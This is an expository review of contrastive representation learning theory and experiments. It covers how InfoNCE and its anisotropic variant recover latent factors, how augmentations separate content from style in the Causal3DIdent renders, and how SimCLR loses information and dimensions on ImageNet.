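1. As the number of negatives grows, the loss approaches (up to constants) the cross-entropy between the true positive conditional and a model of it, $q_h(z^+\mid z)\propto e^{h(z)\cdot h(z^+)/\tau}$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal.
2. If they are equal, $h$ preserves the angle between any two points. This requires a temperature of $1/\kappa$, or a network that can learn the length of its outputs.
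3. A map of the sphere that preserves all angles is a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two.

A rotation may spread hue over several outputs, but it loses nothing, and a linear readout can undo it.

In a test with ten factors and a random invertible network as the generator, a linear map from the learned vectors predicted the factors with an $R^2$ of 99.4%, compared with only 67% for a linear map from the raw observations. The augmentation was so strong that the two views were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of only about 0.10 between their factors at $\kappa=1$ in ten dimensions. Raising $\kappa$ to 10, while the loss still assumed $\kappa=1$, gave an $R^2$ of 99.9%.

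The theorem therefore holds under strong variation, and in practice recovery also works with some mismatch. Recovery failed when Zimmermann and colleagues concentrated the data more tightly than the positive pairs, because positive pairs are then no more similar than negative pairs and the loss provides no useful training signal.

### A separate concentration for each factor

Rusak and colleagues keep the sphere and the uniform data but let each factor vary by its own amount:

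$$p(z^+\mid z)\propto e^{-(z^+-z)^\top\Lambda(z^+-z)}=e^{-\sum_i\Lambda_{ii}(z_i^+-z_i)^2}$$

$\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix with one positive entry per factor. The larger the entry, the closer the factor stays to its value in the first view, so under colour jitter shape has a large entry and hue has a small one. If $z^+$ were not constrained to have length 1, the change in factor $i$ would be Gaussian with variance $1/(2\Lambda_{ii})$. An entry of 25 would then give a standard deviation of 0.14, and an entry of 5 would give 0.32. On a sphere with ten factors, 0.32 is also the standard deviation of each factor across the whole dataset.

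If all entries equal $\lambda$, the formula reduces to the even case with $\kappa=2\lambda$, because $|z^+-z|^2=2-2\,z\cdot z^+$ for unit vectors. An infinite entry would hold its factor exactly fixed. The theory excludes that case, although very large entries come close to it.

Ordinary InfoNCE cannot fit this conditional when the entries differ. For outputs of length 1, its similarity score is a constant minus $|f(x)-f(x^+)|^2/(2\tau)$. A perfect fit would therefore need

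$$\frac{|f(x)-f(x^+)|^2}{2\tau}=\sum_i\Lambda_{ii}(z_i^+-z_i)^2$$

for every pair. The encoder would have to stretch the sphere of factors by $\sqrt{2\tau\Lambda_{ii}}$ along each axis, which turns it into an ellipsoid. But normalisation forces the outputs back onto a sphere, so the encoder has to compromise.

### Why the compromise favours content

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, show which way the loss pushes in the extreme case. They split the factors into a group $u$ that is identical in both views and a group $v$ that varies. They then compare perfect recovery with a slightly distorted version that shrinks the varying group by a factor $k$ and rescales the result to length 1:

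$$h_k(u,v)=\frac{(u,\,kv)}{\sqrt{|u|^2+k^2|v|^2}}$$

The positive pair $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and $(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$ shares a fixed first factor, and its inner product is $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. At $k=0.9$, the map divides this by $0.36+0.81\times0.64=0.878$, which raises the inner product to about 0.41. The inner product is 0.69 at $k=0.5$ and 1 at $k=0$, where only the fixed factor is left.

In general, both views have the same $|v|$ because they have the same $u$ and the same total length. Writing $v^+$ for the varying group in the second view and $t$ for $k^2$, the similarity of the pair is

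$$\frac{|u|^2+t\,v\cdot v^+}{|u|^2+t\,|v|^2}.$$

When $u$ is not zero, its derivative with respect to $t$ has the same sign as $v\cdot v^+-|v|^2$, which is negative whenever $v$ and $v^+$ differ. Shrinking $v$ a little therefore brings positive pairs closer by an amount proportional to $1-k$.

Shrinking $v$ also worsens the push term, because the vectors spread less evenly. But perfect recovery spreads them exactly evenly, which minimizes the push term, so a small change from there has no first-order effect on it. This worsening grows only as $(1-k)^2$, so for $k$ close enough to 1 the improvement in the pull term is larger. For three factors, one of them fixed, and a temperature of 0.3, setting $k=0.9$ improves the pull term by about 0.016 and worsens the push term by about 0.003.

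The proof covers only factors that stay exactly fixed, but the reasoning carries over to uneven variation. Suppose a share $s$ of the factors is style, and let $\rho_c$ and $\rho_s$ be the correlations between the two views for content and style factors. With many factors, shrinking the style group raises the average similarity of positives by approximately

$$2s(1-s)(\rho_c-\rho_s)(1-k).$$

This quantity is zero when all factors are equally stable, no matter how unstable they are, and positive whenever content is more stable than style. The same comparison between factors determined which directions survived in Ziyin and colleagues' linear network with fixed-length outputs.

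At $k=0.9$ the map is still invertible, so every factor remains recoverable despite the shrinking. The argument shows that faithful recovery is not the best solution under InfoNCE, but not how far the best solution departs from it. Unlike a linear encoder, a flexible one can fill the dimensions used for style with complicated functions of the content factors, so the vectors stay well spread without encoding any style.

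*Content suppresses style* (2022), a workshop paper whose authors include Patrik Reizinger and Wieland Brendel, had already described this preference for factors that change little. It proves that, given at least one content factor, a low-rank projector can minimise InfoNCE while making the vectors worse for later tasks. That would be one reason why discarding the projector helps. As a remedy, the paper proposes adaptive temperature factors that treat content and style equally.

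### A loss that learns the weights

Rusak and colleagues, who include both of these researchers, developed the idea into a loss called AnInfoNCE, short for anisotropic InfoNCE. It replaces the cosine with a weighted squared distance:

$$\mathcal L(f,\hat\Lambda)=\mathbb E\left[-\ln\frac{e^{-d(x,x^+)}}{e^{-d(x,x^+)}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-d(x,x_i^-)}}\right],\qquad d(x,y)=\sum_j\hat\Lambda_{jj}\big(f_j(x)-f_j(y)\big)^2$$

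Training adjusts the positive weights $\hat\Lambda_{jj}$ together with the encoder, whose outputs still have length 1. Ordinary InfoNCE is the special case in which every weight equals $1/(2\tau)$. With weights of 25 for shape and 5 for hue, a difference of 0.2 in shape counts as much as one of 0.45 in hue. The encoder can then keep hue at full size without a large penalty for hue changes within positive pairs.

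The theorem states that at the global minimum the learned weights equal the true entries of $\Lambda$, possibly in a different order, and the encoder recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection that mixes only factors with equal entries. Unevenness is an advantage here because a factor whose entry differs from all others gets its own output, up to sign. When all the entries are equal, any rotation of all the factors is possible.

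The proof starts from the classification task behind the loss. Given an anchor and $M+1$ candidates, the best possible classifier scores each candidate by the logarithm of a density ratio: how likely the candidate is as a positive, divided by how likely it is as a negative. Adding a term that depends only on the anchor changes nothing, because it cancels in the softmax. The negatives are uniform on the sphere, so the log ratio equals $-(z^+-z)^\top\Lambda(z^+-z)$ plus a constant. The loss can reproduce this score exactly, by inverting the generator and setting $\hat\Lambda=\Lambda$. Every other minimiser must reproduce it too, which means that

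$$\sum_j\hat\Lambda_{jj}\big(h_j(z)-h_j(z')\big)^2=\sum_i\Lambda_{ii}(z_i-z_i')^2\quad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

If we stretch each axis on both sides by the square root of its weight, the equation means that $h$ preserves ordinary distances. So $h$ must stretch the factors, rotate or reflect them, undo the stretch, and possibly add a constant. The constant must be zero because $h(z)$ and $h(-z)$ both have length 1. The remaining map must also send every unit vector to a unit vector, so the rotation or reflection cannot mix axes that are stretched by different amounts. Unlike the theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues, this one holds without taking the limit of infinitely many negatives.

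The last step depends on the sphere. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2023) proves recovery for four contrastive losses in flat space, without requiring uniform data. It also allows each factor its own scale, but its theorems assume that the distance in the loss matches the true one. With squared distances, one cannot identify individual factors in this setting, because any rotation of the stretched axes fits equally well. On the sphere, most of those rotations would give outputs of the wrong length.

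### Tests with known generators

Rusak and colleagues trained encoders on ten factors, with a random invertible network as the generator. They set the entries in $\Lambda$ to 5 for five factors and varied the entry for the other five. When the second group was more stable (content) than the first (style), ordinary InfoNCE failed to recover the style factors, with an $R^2$ of about 0. AnInfoNCE recovered both groups well over a wide range of values. With the second group's entry at 25, it learned content before style, reached the lowest possible loss and found weights close to the true ones.

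An entry of 5 for all ten factors would correspond to $\kappa=10$, for which Zimmermann and colleagues measured 99.9% recovery with ordinary InfoNCE. The style factors in the uneven test varied no more than those factors did, and far less than the factors at $\kappa=1$, which the encoder also recovered. Raising the other five entries from 5 to 25 makes those factors more stable and weakens the augmentation overall, yet the encoder loses the factors whose entries stayed at 5. In this model, then, uneven augmentation causes the information loss, and strong augmentation does not if it affects all factors equally. The two experiments used separate training runs and somewhat different conditionals, but these differences could not easily explain a gap between 99.9% and 0.

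To get closer to real images, Rusak and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and used its decoder as the generator. They drew ten factors and changed them according to a chosen $\Lambda$, so each positive pair was two digit-like images with known factors. With two groups of factors, InfoNCE again lost the style group completely. Losing style factors also reduced the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on real MNIST digits, whereas accuracy stayed stable under AnInfoNCE.

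They then gave each of the ten factors a different entry, spaced evenly from 5 up to 50 or 200:

| Range of the entries of $\Lambda$ | $R^2$ with InfoNCE | $R^2$ with AnInfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 50 | 77.4% | 99.7% |
| 5 to 200 | 76.3% | 99.6% |

A gradual range is much less damaging than a split into two groups, and quadrupling the top value makes little difference. The scores are averages over all factors, so an $R^2$ of 77% could mean that a few factors were lost or that many were recovered slightly less accurately. Even AnInfoNCE underestimated the weights above 100, but it still recovered the factors.

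These tests have few factors and a generator that matches the theory. When Rusak and colleagues increased the number of factors, or made the positive pairs more concentrated, recovery got worse unless they also enlarged the batch. All factors varied equally in these checks, so unevenness was not the cause. If positives are very close together, the nearest vector to any anchor is always its partner, so the network can solve the classification task without arranging the remaining images correctly. In one comparison, factors with an entry of 75 took longer to learn than factors with an entry of 25.

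This finding compares separate runs in which all factors are equally stable, while the earlier finding that content comes before style compares factors within one run, so the two don't contradict each other. Matthes and colleagues also found that more factors and higher concentration made recovery worse for all four of their losses. Image encoders often have 512 to 2,048 outputs. Rusak and colleagues, extrapolating from their small tests, expect that so many dimensions would need extremely large batches, which is also a difficulty for AnInfoNCE with real augmentations.

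Learning a weight for each dimension is not enough by itself. TriCL, an earlier method, also learns these weights but applies them to the outputs instead of the differences between outputs. Its theorem guarantees that two trained encoders agree up to a linear map, but does not relate either encoder to the true factors. In a test with 20 factors, Rusak and colleagues found AnInfoNCE more stable and accurate than TriCL, especially when half the factors had an entry of 15 and the other half 250.

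### Hard negatives and several sets of augmentations

Practitioners often choose hard negatives, which resemble the anchor, to make the classification task harder. The theory extends to them if their conditional distribution has the same form as that of the positives, with a matrix $\Lambda^-$ in place of $\Lambda^+$. The log density ratio then depends on $\Lambda^+-\Lambda^-$, which AnInfoNCE learns as its weights. Each factor must vary less in positives than in negatives.

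Because the entries for the negatives are subtracted from those for the positives, hard negatives can make the problem more or less uneven. Suppose the positives have entries of 25 for shape and 5 for hue. Negatives with an entry of 4 for both leave 21 and 1, which raises the ratio from 5 to 21. Negatives that resemble the anchor only in shape, with entries of 20 and 0, leave 5 and 5. The even theorem would then apply, and ordinary InfoNCE at the matching temperature could recover both factors. But building such negatives requires knowing which factors are content.

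In a test with 20 factors, Rusak and colleagues confirmed that the loss is lowest at the predicted difference. Fine-tuning an encoder with three hard negatives per example improved recovery more than continuing the ordinary training did.

Their other extension trains one encoder on several sets of augmentations, with separate weights for each set, and sums the losses. Hue, for example, can be style in one set (colour jitter) and content in another (blur). If every pair of factors has different entries in at least one set, the encoder recovers each factor individually, up to order and sign.

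The test again used 20 factors. Three were very stable in both sets, with entries of 400, and the other seventeen had entries of 15 in one set and 250 in the other. InfoNCE reached an $R^2$ of 0.48, AnInfoNCE 0.93 and the combined loss 0.98. Rusak and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether real augmentations can be designed to complement each other this well.

### Factors that never vary

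All these results for AnInfoNCE assume finite entries in $\Lambda$, so each factor varies at least a little. Zaliaduonis and colleagues study what happens when some factors never change. (Recovering the exactly fixed factors has a theorem of its own, which belongs to the experiments on rendered objects.) Their diversity condition requires that, from almost any anchor, the second view can land in every region of factor space that has positive probability in the data:

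$$P(z^+\in A\mid z)=0\ \Rightarrow\ P(z\in A)=0\quad\text{for every region } A.$$

The condition fails if augmentation never changes hue, because a red mug then has no blue positives. The von Mises–Fisher distribution always satisfies the condition because its density is positive everywhere on the sphere. For that distribution, Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove recovery up to a rotation or reflection. They drop Zimmermann and colleagues' requirement that the map be differentiable. When the condition fails because some factors are fixed, no rotation or reflection minimises the loss, by the shrinking argument above.

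The diversity condition is not sufficient for recovery, although the paper's conclusion can be read as saying it is. The uneven conditional distribution of Rusak and colleagues also has positive density everywhere, so it satisfies the condition, yet InfoNCE loses the style factors. The ordinary loss recovers the factors only if they vary by equal amounts and the diversity condition holds.

To test the theory, Zaliaduonis and colleagues used three factors on a sphere and five generators: one that leaves the factors unchanged, a linear map, an invertible network, a "patches" generator that rotates slices of the sphere by different angles, and a spiral that twists the sphere around its axis. In one condition all factors varied evenly, and in the others the first factor stayed fixed. The table gives the $R^2$ for all three factors together. The encoder was a general-purpose network except in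 the last column, where it had the structure of the generator's inverse.

| Generator | All factors vary | One fixed | One fixed, corrected loss | One fixed, suited encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | not available |
| Patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

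Fixing one factor reduced $R^2$ to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four generators. For the spiral, $R^2$ averaged 0.72 but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33. In a separate test with ten factors and a linear generator, fixing just one factor reduced $R^2$ from 0.97 to 0.02.

The encoder may still have kept information about the factors despite its low scores. An encoder that kept only the fixed factor, in linear form, would score 0.33, so a score of 0.06 shows that even this factor was no longer linearly readable. The final loss suggests what happened to it. With 2,000 negatives and a temperature of 0.3, the lowest loss that any encoder can reach is about 5.70. This is the sum of $-1/0.3=-3.33$ from identical vectors for both views, 1.43 from a perfectly even spread, and $\ln 2000=7.60$ from the number of negatives. The general-purpose network reached 5.71 when the generator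 left the factors unchanged.

A loss this low requires the two views of an input to get almost the same vector, so the vector must depend almost entirely on the fixed factor. It also requires the vectors to cover the sphere evenly. The encoder must therefore have wound the fixed factor around the sphere like thread around a ball. All three output dimensions are in use, so the spectrum shows no dimensional collapse, but the two varying factors are lost. The suited encoder kept all three factors and had a higher loss, 6.06. A better optimiser would not have helped the general-purpose network, because its loss was already lower than the suited encoder's.

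The corrected loss draws negatives that share the anchor's fixed factor, so this factor no longer helps to identify the positive. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that any rotation or reflection then minimises the loss, but other maps can too. The scores of 0.60 to 0.65 are consistent with an encoder that drops the fixed factor instead. In the experiments, the two varying factors turn through an angle whose distribution does not depend on the fixed factor, so an encoder that outputs only their direction can reach the minimum. Such an encoder would have an $R^2$ of 0.62 and a loss of 6.69. The measured values for the unchanged generator are 0.63 and 6.69.

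If ordinary negatives reward only the fixed factor and corrected negatives only the varying ones, a mixture might preserve both. Mixing helped for some generators. With the general-purpose encoder, $R^2$ peaked at 0.82 for both patches (with 30% corrected negatives) and the spiral (with 50%). For the unchanged generator, no mixture did better than corrected negatives alone. In real data the fixed factors are unknown, so Zaliaduonis and colleagues suggest substituting further augmented views of the anchor for corrected negatives. They present the corrected loss mainly as a theoretical diagnosis, partly because separate negatives for every anchor take a lot of memory.

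The suited encoders did better with the ordinary loss because their structure makes it hard to represent the thread-like solution. They also had a large advantage because each one was built with knowledge of its generator. Nobody can write down the inverse of the process that produces photographs, but convolutional networks have some relevant structure, such as treating an object similarly wherever it appears. On CIFAR-10, Zaliaduonis and colleagues compared a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network of similar size. The ResNet had the highest probe accuracy under all three augmentation recipes, and its lead over the fully connected network was larger without cropping. This fits the idea that architecture matters more when augmentation varies fewer factors, but a probe for the object's class cannot show whether the network recovered the other factors.

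## Rendered objects: which factors survive cropping and colour changes

When some factors never change within a positive pair, InfoNCE no longer recovers all the factors, but it may still recover the fixed ones. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about recovering the fixed factors in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They also trained encoders on computer-rendered objects and measured which factors the encoders retained under each augmentation.

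### Fixed content, varying style

The model splits the latent factors into two blocks, $z=(c,s)$. Here the terms are absolute: the content $c$ is identical in both views, and the style $s$ may change. For each pair, the augmentation picks a random subset of the style factors and changes only those. A smooth, invertible generator $g$ turns the factors into an image, as before. The encoder $f$ has exactly as many outputs as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1, and minimises

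$$\mathcal L(f)=\mathbb E\,|f(x)-f(x^+)|^2-H(f(x)).$$

$H$ is the differential entropy, which is largest when the outputs spread evenly over the unit cube. With many negatives, the pull and push terms of InfoNCE approximate these two terms.

The theorem states that every smooth encoder that minimises this loss satisfies $f(g(c,s))=h(c)$ for some invertible map $h$. The output then contains all the information about content and none about style, except what content itself reveals. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this block identifiability. The proof has three steps:

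1. The lowest possible loss is zero. An encoder can reach it by extracting the content and rescaling it to fill the cube evenly. Both views then get the same output, and an even spread over the unit cube has an entropy of zero, the maximum.
2. An encoder with zero loss cannot depend on style. If its output changed with hue anywhere, it would change steadily over some small range of hues. Colour jitter sometimes moves hue within that range, so some positive pairs would get different outputs.
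3. The map from content to output must be one-to-one, because a smooth map that folded the content over itself could not produce an even spread.

Step 1 requires content to stay exactly fixed. Step 2 requires every style factor to have some chance of changing, and to be able to take any nearby value when it does. The size of the change doesn't matter, so even faint colour jitter should remove hue completely. The factors can also depend on one another, whereas most earlier identifiability theorems required them to be independent.

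The encoder must also have the right number of outputs, which the review *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) also lists as a requirement. Too few outputs lose some content, while too many leave space that content alone cannot fill, so the entropy term rewards the encoder for adding style. In *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) measured how much style was kept on images of coloured two-dimensional shapes. With the standard SimCLR loss, this depended on the strength of the augmentation, with an $R^2$ for style of 0.75 under weak augmentation, 0.74 under medium and 0.38 under strong. When they increased the weight of the pull term until the two views nearly matched, these values fell to 0.08 or less, and the $R^2$ for content stayed at 1.0.

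If the theorem's conditions hold, style is missing entirely, yet the spectrum shows no dimensional collapse.

The map $h$ may also bend and mix the content factors. Even the thread-like encoding in Zaliaduonis and colleagues' experiments would count as block identification, as long as the thread never crossed itself.

After mixing, no single output corresponds to a single factor. For example, an encoder could output the sum and the difference of an object's horizontal and vertical position. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) proposes a way to rule out such mixtures. Content may fluctuate around a stable average for each image, and every image has its own recorded augmentation strength. If the variances of two factors respond differently to that strength, their sum and difference become correlated for some images, which reveals the mixture. Smith proves that this method separates individual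 factors in a Gaussian model.

### Style that content predicts

If most of the mugs in a dataset are red, an encoder that keeps only shape still allows a good guess at hue. Von Kügelgen and colleagues measured this effect with five content and five style factors, a random invertible network as the generator and an encoder with five outputs. A non-linear regression then predicted the factors from the outputs:

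| Chance that each style factor changes | Dependence between factors | $R^2$ for content | $R^2$ for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | None | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Within each block | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | Within each block, and of style on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The two increases in the style score have different causes. Statistical dependence within the content block makes the content factors partly redundant, so three outputs capture almost all of the content, and the encoder actually encodes some style with the spare capacity.

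When style depends causally on content, the style score rises even if the encoder encodes no style. In this set-up, content accounts for roughly five sixths of the variance of a typical style factor, so a perfect content encoder would score about 0.8 on style. A style score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what content alone would predict. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, extend the theorem to any number of views and warn that $R^2$ is a limited measure for this reason.

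### The Causal3DIdent images

For a more realistic test, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered 224 by 224 pixel images. Each shows one coloured object above a coloured ground, lit by a coloured spotlight. The object belongs to one of seven classes: teapot, hare, dragon, cow, armadillo, horse or head. Ten continuous factors describe the rest of the scene: three coordinates for the object's position, three angles for its rotation, the position of the spotlight, and the hues of the object, background and spotlight.

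Class, spotlight position, spotlight hue and background hue are independent of one another, and the object's rotation, position and hue depend on them. Class influences all three, and for most classes the spotlight's position also affects the object's position. Hares tend to have a hue between those of the background and the spotlight, as a form of camouflage.

The published distributions imply that, if all classes are equally common, knowing the class alone gives an $R^2$ of about 0.28 for each rotation angle and 0.31 for object hue. For the three position coordinates it gives 0, 0.47 and 0, an average of 0.16. Scores near these values are therefore not evidence that the encoder kept anything besides class.

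The encoder was a ResNet-18 followed by a 100-dimensional layer and an 8-dimensional output, trained with InfoNCE. Large crops kept 80% to 100% of the image's area, and small crops kept 8% to 100%, as in SimCLR. Both crop settings included random flips. Colour distortion combined SimCLR's jitter and greyscale steps, and rotation turned the whole image by a multiple of 90 degrees.

### What each augmentation leaves

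For class, the table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier, where guessing gives 0.14. For the other factors, it gives the $R^2$ of a non-linear regression. The values for position and rotation are averages over their three components. All measurements use the eight outputs on which the loss acts.

| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Spotlight hue |
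|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected from class alone* | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crop | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crop | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Colour distortion, rotation | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
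| Colour distortion, large crop | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Colour distortion, small crop | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colour distortion, small crop, rotation | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

When small crops were the only augmentation, the encoder retained only background hue. Cropping hardly changes the background colour, so the encoder can use it to identify the positive and ignore the object. Even object class could be predicted no better than by guessing, although cropping doesn't change it. Chen and colleagues suspected the same colour shortcut in photographs.

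The encoder also stored the background hue in a strongly non-linear form. A linear regression from the eight outputs reached an $R^2$ of only 0.17, while a non-linear regression reached 1.00. A linear regression from the 100-dimensional layer just before the outputs reached 0.99. An encoder that mapped a single factor onto a curve winding through several output dimensions would produce this pattern, but von Kügelgen and colleagues did not report the spectrum or the shape of the outputs.

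Large crops and rotation also preserved object hue. Both keep most of the object in view, whereas a small crop can miss it. Unlike cropping, colour distortion removed the hues and preserved much of the object's position. None of these augmentations preserved class well on its own.

Class became almost perfectly readable only when colour distortion was combined with cropping. Colour distortion makes background hue unreliable for matching views, and cropping does the same for position, so the encoder has to use other properties. The scores for rotation and spotlight position also rose. Adding large crops to colour distortion raised the rotation score from 0.33 to 0.74, although large crops alone had left it at 0.02. The information an augmentation removes therefore depends on which other clues remain.

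When von Kügelgen and colleagues combined small crops with colour distortion, only the scores for the three hues fell to the level that class alone explains. Spotlight position scored 0.93 and the third position coordinate scored 0.70, although both are independent of class. Rotation scored twice what class alone would predict. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content variable.

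In the last row of the table, adding rotation to small crops and colour distortion raised the score for background hue from 0.02 to 0.78, even though the colour distortion was as strong as before. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that crops and rotation both encourage the encoder to use the background. Rotation makes the object's position and orientation less stable, so hue becomes more stable by comparison. With large crops, background hue stayed at 0.01, so the effect seems sensitive to crop size.

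### Changing the factors directly

An image augmentation rarely changes one factor at a time. To separate the theory from this complication, von Kügelgen and colleagues also made positive pairs by changing chosen factors and looking up the rendered image closest to the new values:

| Factors changed | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Spotlight hue |
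|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Rotations | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Rotations and hues | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The encoder excluded style almost exactly as the theorem predicts. When positions changed, the three object coordinates scored 0.01, 0.47 and 0.01, very close to the 0, 0.47 and 0 expected from class alone. When rotations changed, the rotations scored 0.28, as expected. The scores of 0.47 and 0.28 reflect the dependence of style on class rather than partly preserved style.

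The encoder did much worse at keeping content. If only the hues change, class, position, rotation and spotlight position should all survive. But rotation scored 0.30, barely more than class alone provides, and the third position coordinate scored 0.15. The size of the output cannot explain this, because there were eight content factors and eight output dimensions. InfoNCE with cosine similarity ignores the length of the output vector, which leaves seven degrees of freedom, but that would explain losing only one factor, not four.

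Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that there were too few negatives. Once the encoder can tell the positive from all the negatives by class, lighting and part of the position, the remaining content is redundant. The look-up may also have let some of the content vary slightly, since the closest available image need not match exactly in the factors meant to stay fixed.

Much of the missing information was still present one layer earlier. In that layer of 100 numbers, the third position coordinate scored 0.88 and the rotation angles about 0.7. Von Kügelgen and colleagues infer that this layer is useful because it preserves content, and say that its style scores are not significantly higher than the output's, but for some factors they clearly are. When positions changed directly, the score for the object's first coordinate rose from 0.01 at the output to 0.78 in the earlier layer. With colour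 distortion and small crops, the score for background hue rose from 0.02 to 0.58, so the last layer discarded style as well as content.

Class survived every direct change but none of the single image augmentations. One reason may be that augmentation creates images that the renderer could not. Colour distortion varies colours along about three dimensions, while each hue in the dataset varies along one. The encoder can then use regularities in the distorted images instead of class, such as relations between colours that the distortion leaves intact. Rotating the image changes the object's position as well as its orientation.

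### An implicit choice of what to discard

Because content is defined as whatever stays the same in both views, choosing an augmentation also means choosing what the encoder should discard. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care in safety-critical uses such as medical imaging, where a property that the augmentation changes may matter for the diagnosis. Their experiment also shows that an augmentation can remove more than intended, since small crops chosen to make an encoder invariant to position would also make it lose class, rotation and object hue.

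Eastwood and colleagues train several output spaces at once, each on pairs of views that share a different augmentation setting. For example, if two views receive the same colour change but different crops, colour counts as content for that space. They prove that this method recovers content and the individual style factors if all of these are independent after augmentation. They consider recovering the style factors infeasible when style depends on content and augmentation only shifts the style, as in most realistic cases.

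The Causal3DIdent scores depend on the training method. Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Barlow Twins, which penalises correlations between outputs instead of using negatives. Most patterns were similar, but with small crops and colour distortion, the score for background hue was 0.02 with SimCLR, 0.85 with Barlow Twins at its default penalty, and 0.16 with Barlow Twins at ten times that penalty.

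Rendered scenes with one object, a plain ground and ten factors are also far simpler than photographs, which offer many more clues for matching two views. Von Kügelgen and colleagues then tested MPI3D-real, a set of over a million small photographs of objects moved by a robotic arm. Small crops again preserved background colour perfectly but reduced the score for object colour to 0.09, while colour distortion reduced the score for background colour to 0.09. But camera height scored 1.00 under every augmentation, and combining crops with colour distortion did not recover object shape, which scored 0.00. The shape result is hard to interpret, because even a network trained with labels on the original photographs scored only 0.25.

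## SimCLR on ImageNet: empty dimensions and missing information

ImageNet's photographs have no recorded latent factors, so researchers cannot score an encoder on them factor by factor, as von Kügelgen and colleagues did with rendered objects. Two indirect measurements have revealed losses in full-size SimCLR models. In 2020, Chen and colleagues tested for missing information by measuring how well a classifier could tell from the vectors which augmentation an image had received. A year later, Jing and colleagues measured the spectrum of the vectors and found empty dimensions. The two teams studied different networks, so neither result shows that the missing information and the empty dimensions occur together.

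### Reading the augmentation from the vector

Chen and colleagues found that a linear probe identified objects over ten percentage points more accurately from the backbone's output than from the projector's. They suspected that the loss trains the projector to discard whatever the augmentations change, such as an object's colour or orientation, while the backbone keeps more of this information.

To test this, they trained small non-linear classifiers to identify the augmentation from either the backbone output or the projector output. They widened the projector's output from 128 to 2,048 numbers so that both vectors had the same size. The usual SimCLR recipe already included greyscale conversion. For the other three tests, they added one augmentation to the training recipe: rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees, Gaussian noise, or Sobel filtering, which reduces an image to its edges. In every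 test, the encoder had therefore trained on positive pairs that could differ in the property tested.

The last two columns of the table rescale the accuracies so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100.

| Task | Guessing | Backbone | Projector | Backbone, rescaled | Projector, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 97 | 87 |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% | 57 | 1 |
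| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% | 99 | 19 |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% | 93 | 13 |

Almost all information about rotation is lost in the projector. The classifiers were non-linear, so a simple change of coordinates can't explain the loss. A shortage of dimensions can't explain it either, since two are enough to represent four rotations as the corners of a square, and the projector had 2,048.

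Greyscale is the exception, possibly because both views keep some colour in most positive pairs, so even rough information about the original hue can help to match them. If the vector represents hue even coarsely, a classifier can tell coloured views from grey ones.

The test compares two layers of the same network. It doesn't include a network trained without rotation, so it can't show how much of the backbone's weaker score for rotation comes from the augmentation. Rotation may simply be harder to recognise than noise.

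Chen and colleagues also found early signs that the projector leaves much of its space unused. Changing the number of its outputs made little difference to the backbone's accuracy. When they replaced the projector with a single 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, the trained matrix had few large eigenvalues, which they interpreted as approximately low rank. They did not report the covariance of the resulting vectors.

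### The spectrum of the output

Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a ResNet-50 backbone and a two-layer projector, then measured the covariance of the 128-number output vectors for the validation images. Their augmentations were close to the original recipe but also included solarisation, which inverts the brighter pixels. The singular values of the covariance matrix dropped sharply at the end of the spectrum. They report only that "a number of" singular values fell to zero, while Meta AI puts the number at about 30, which leaves roughly 98 dimensions in use.

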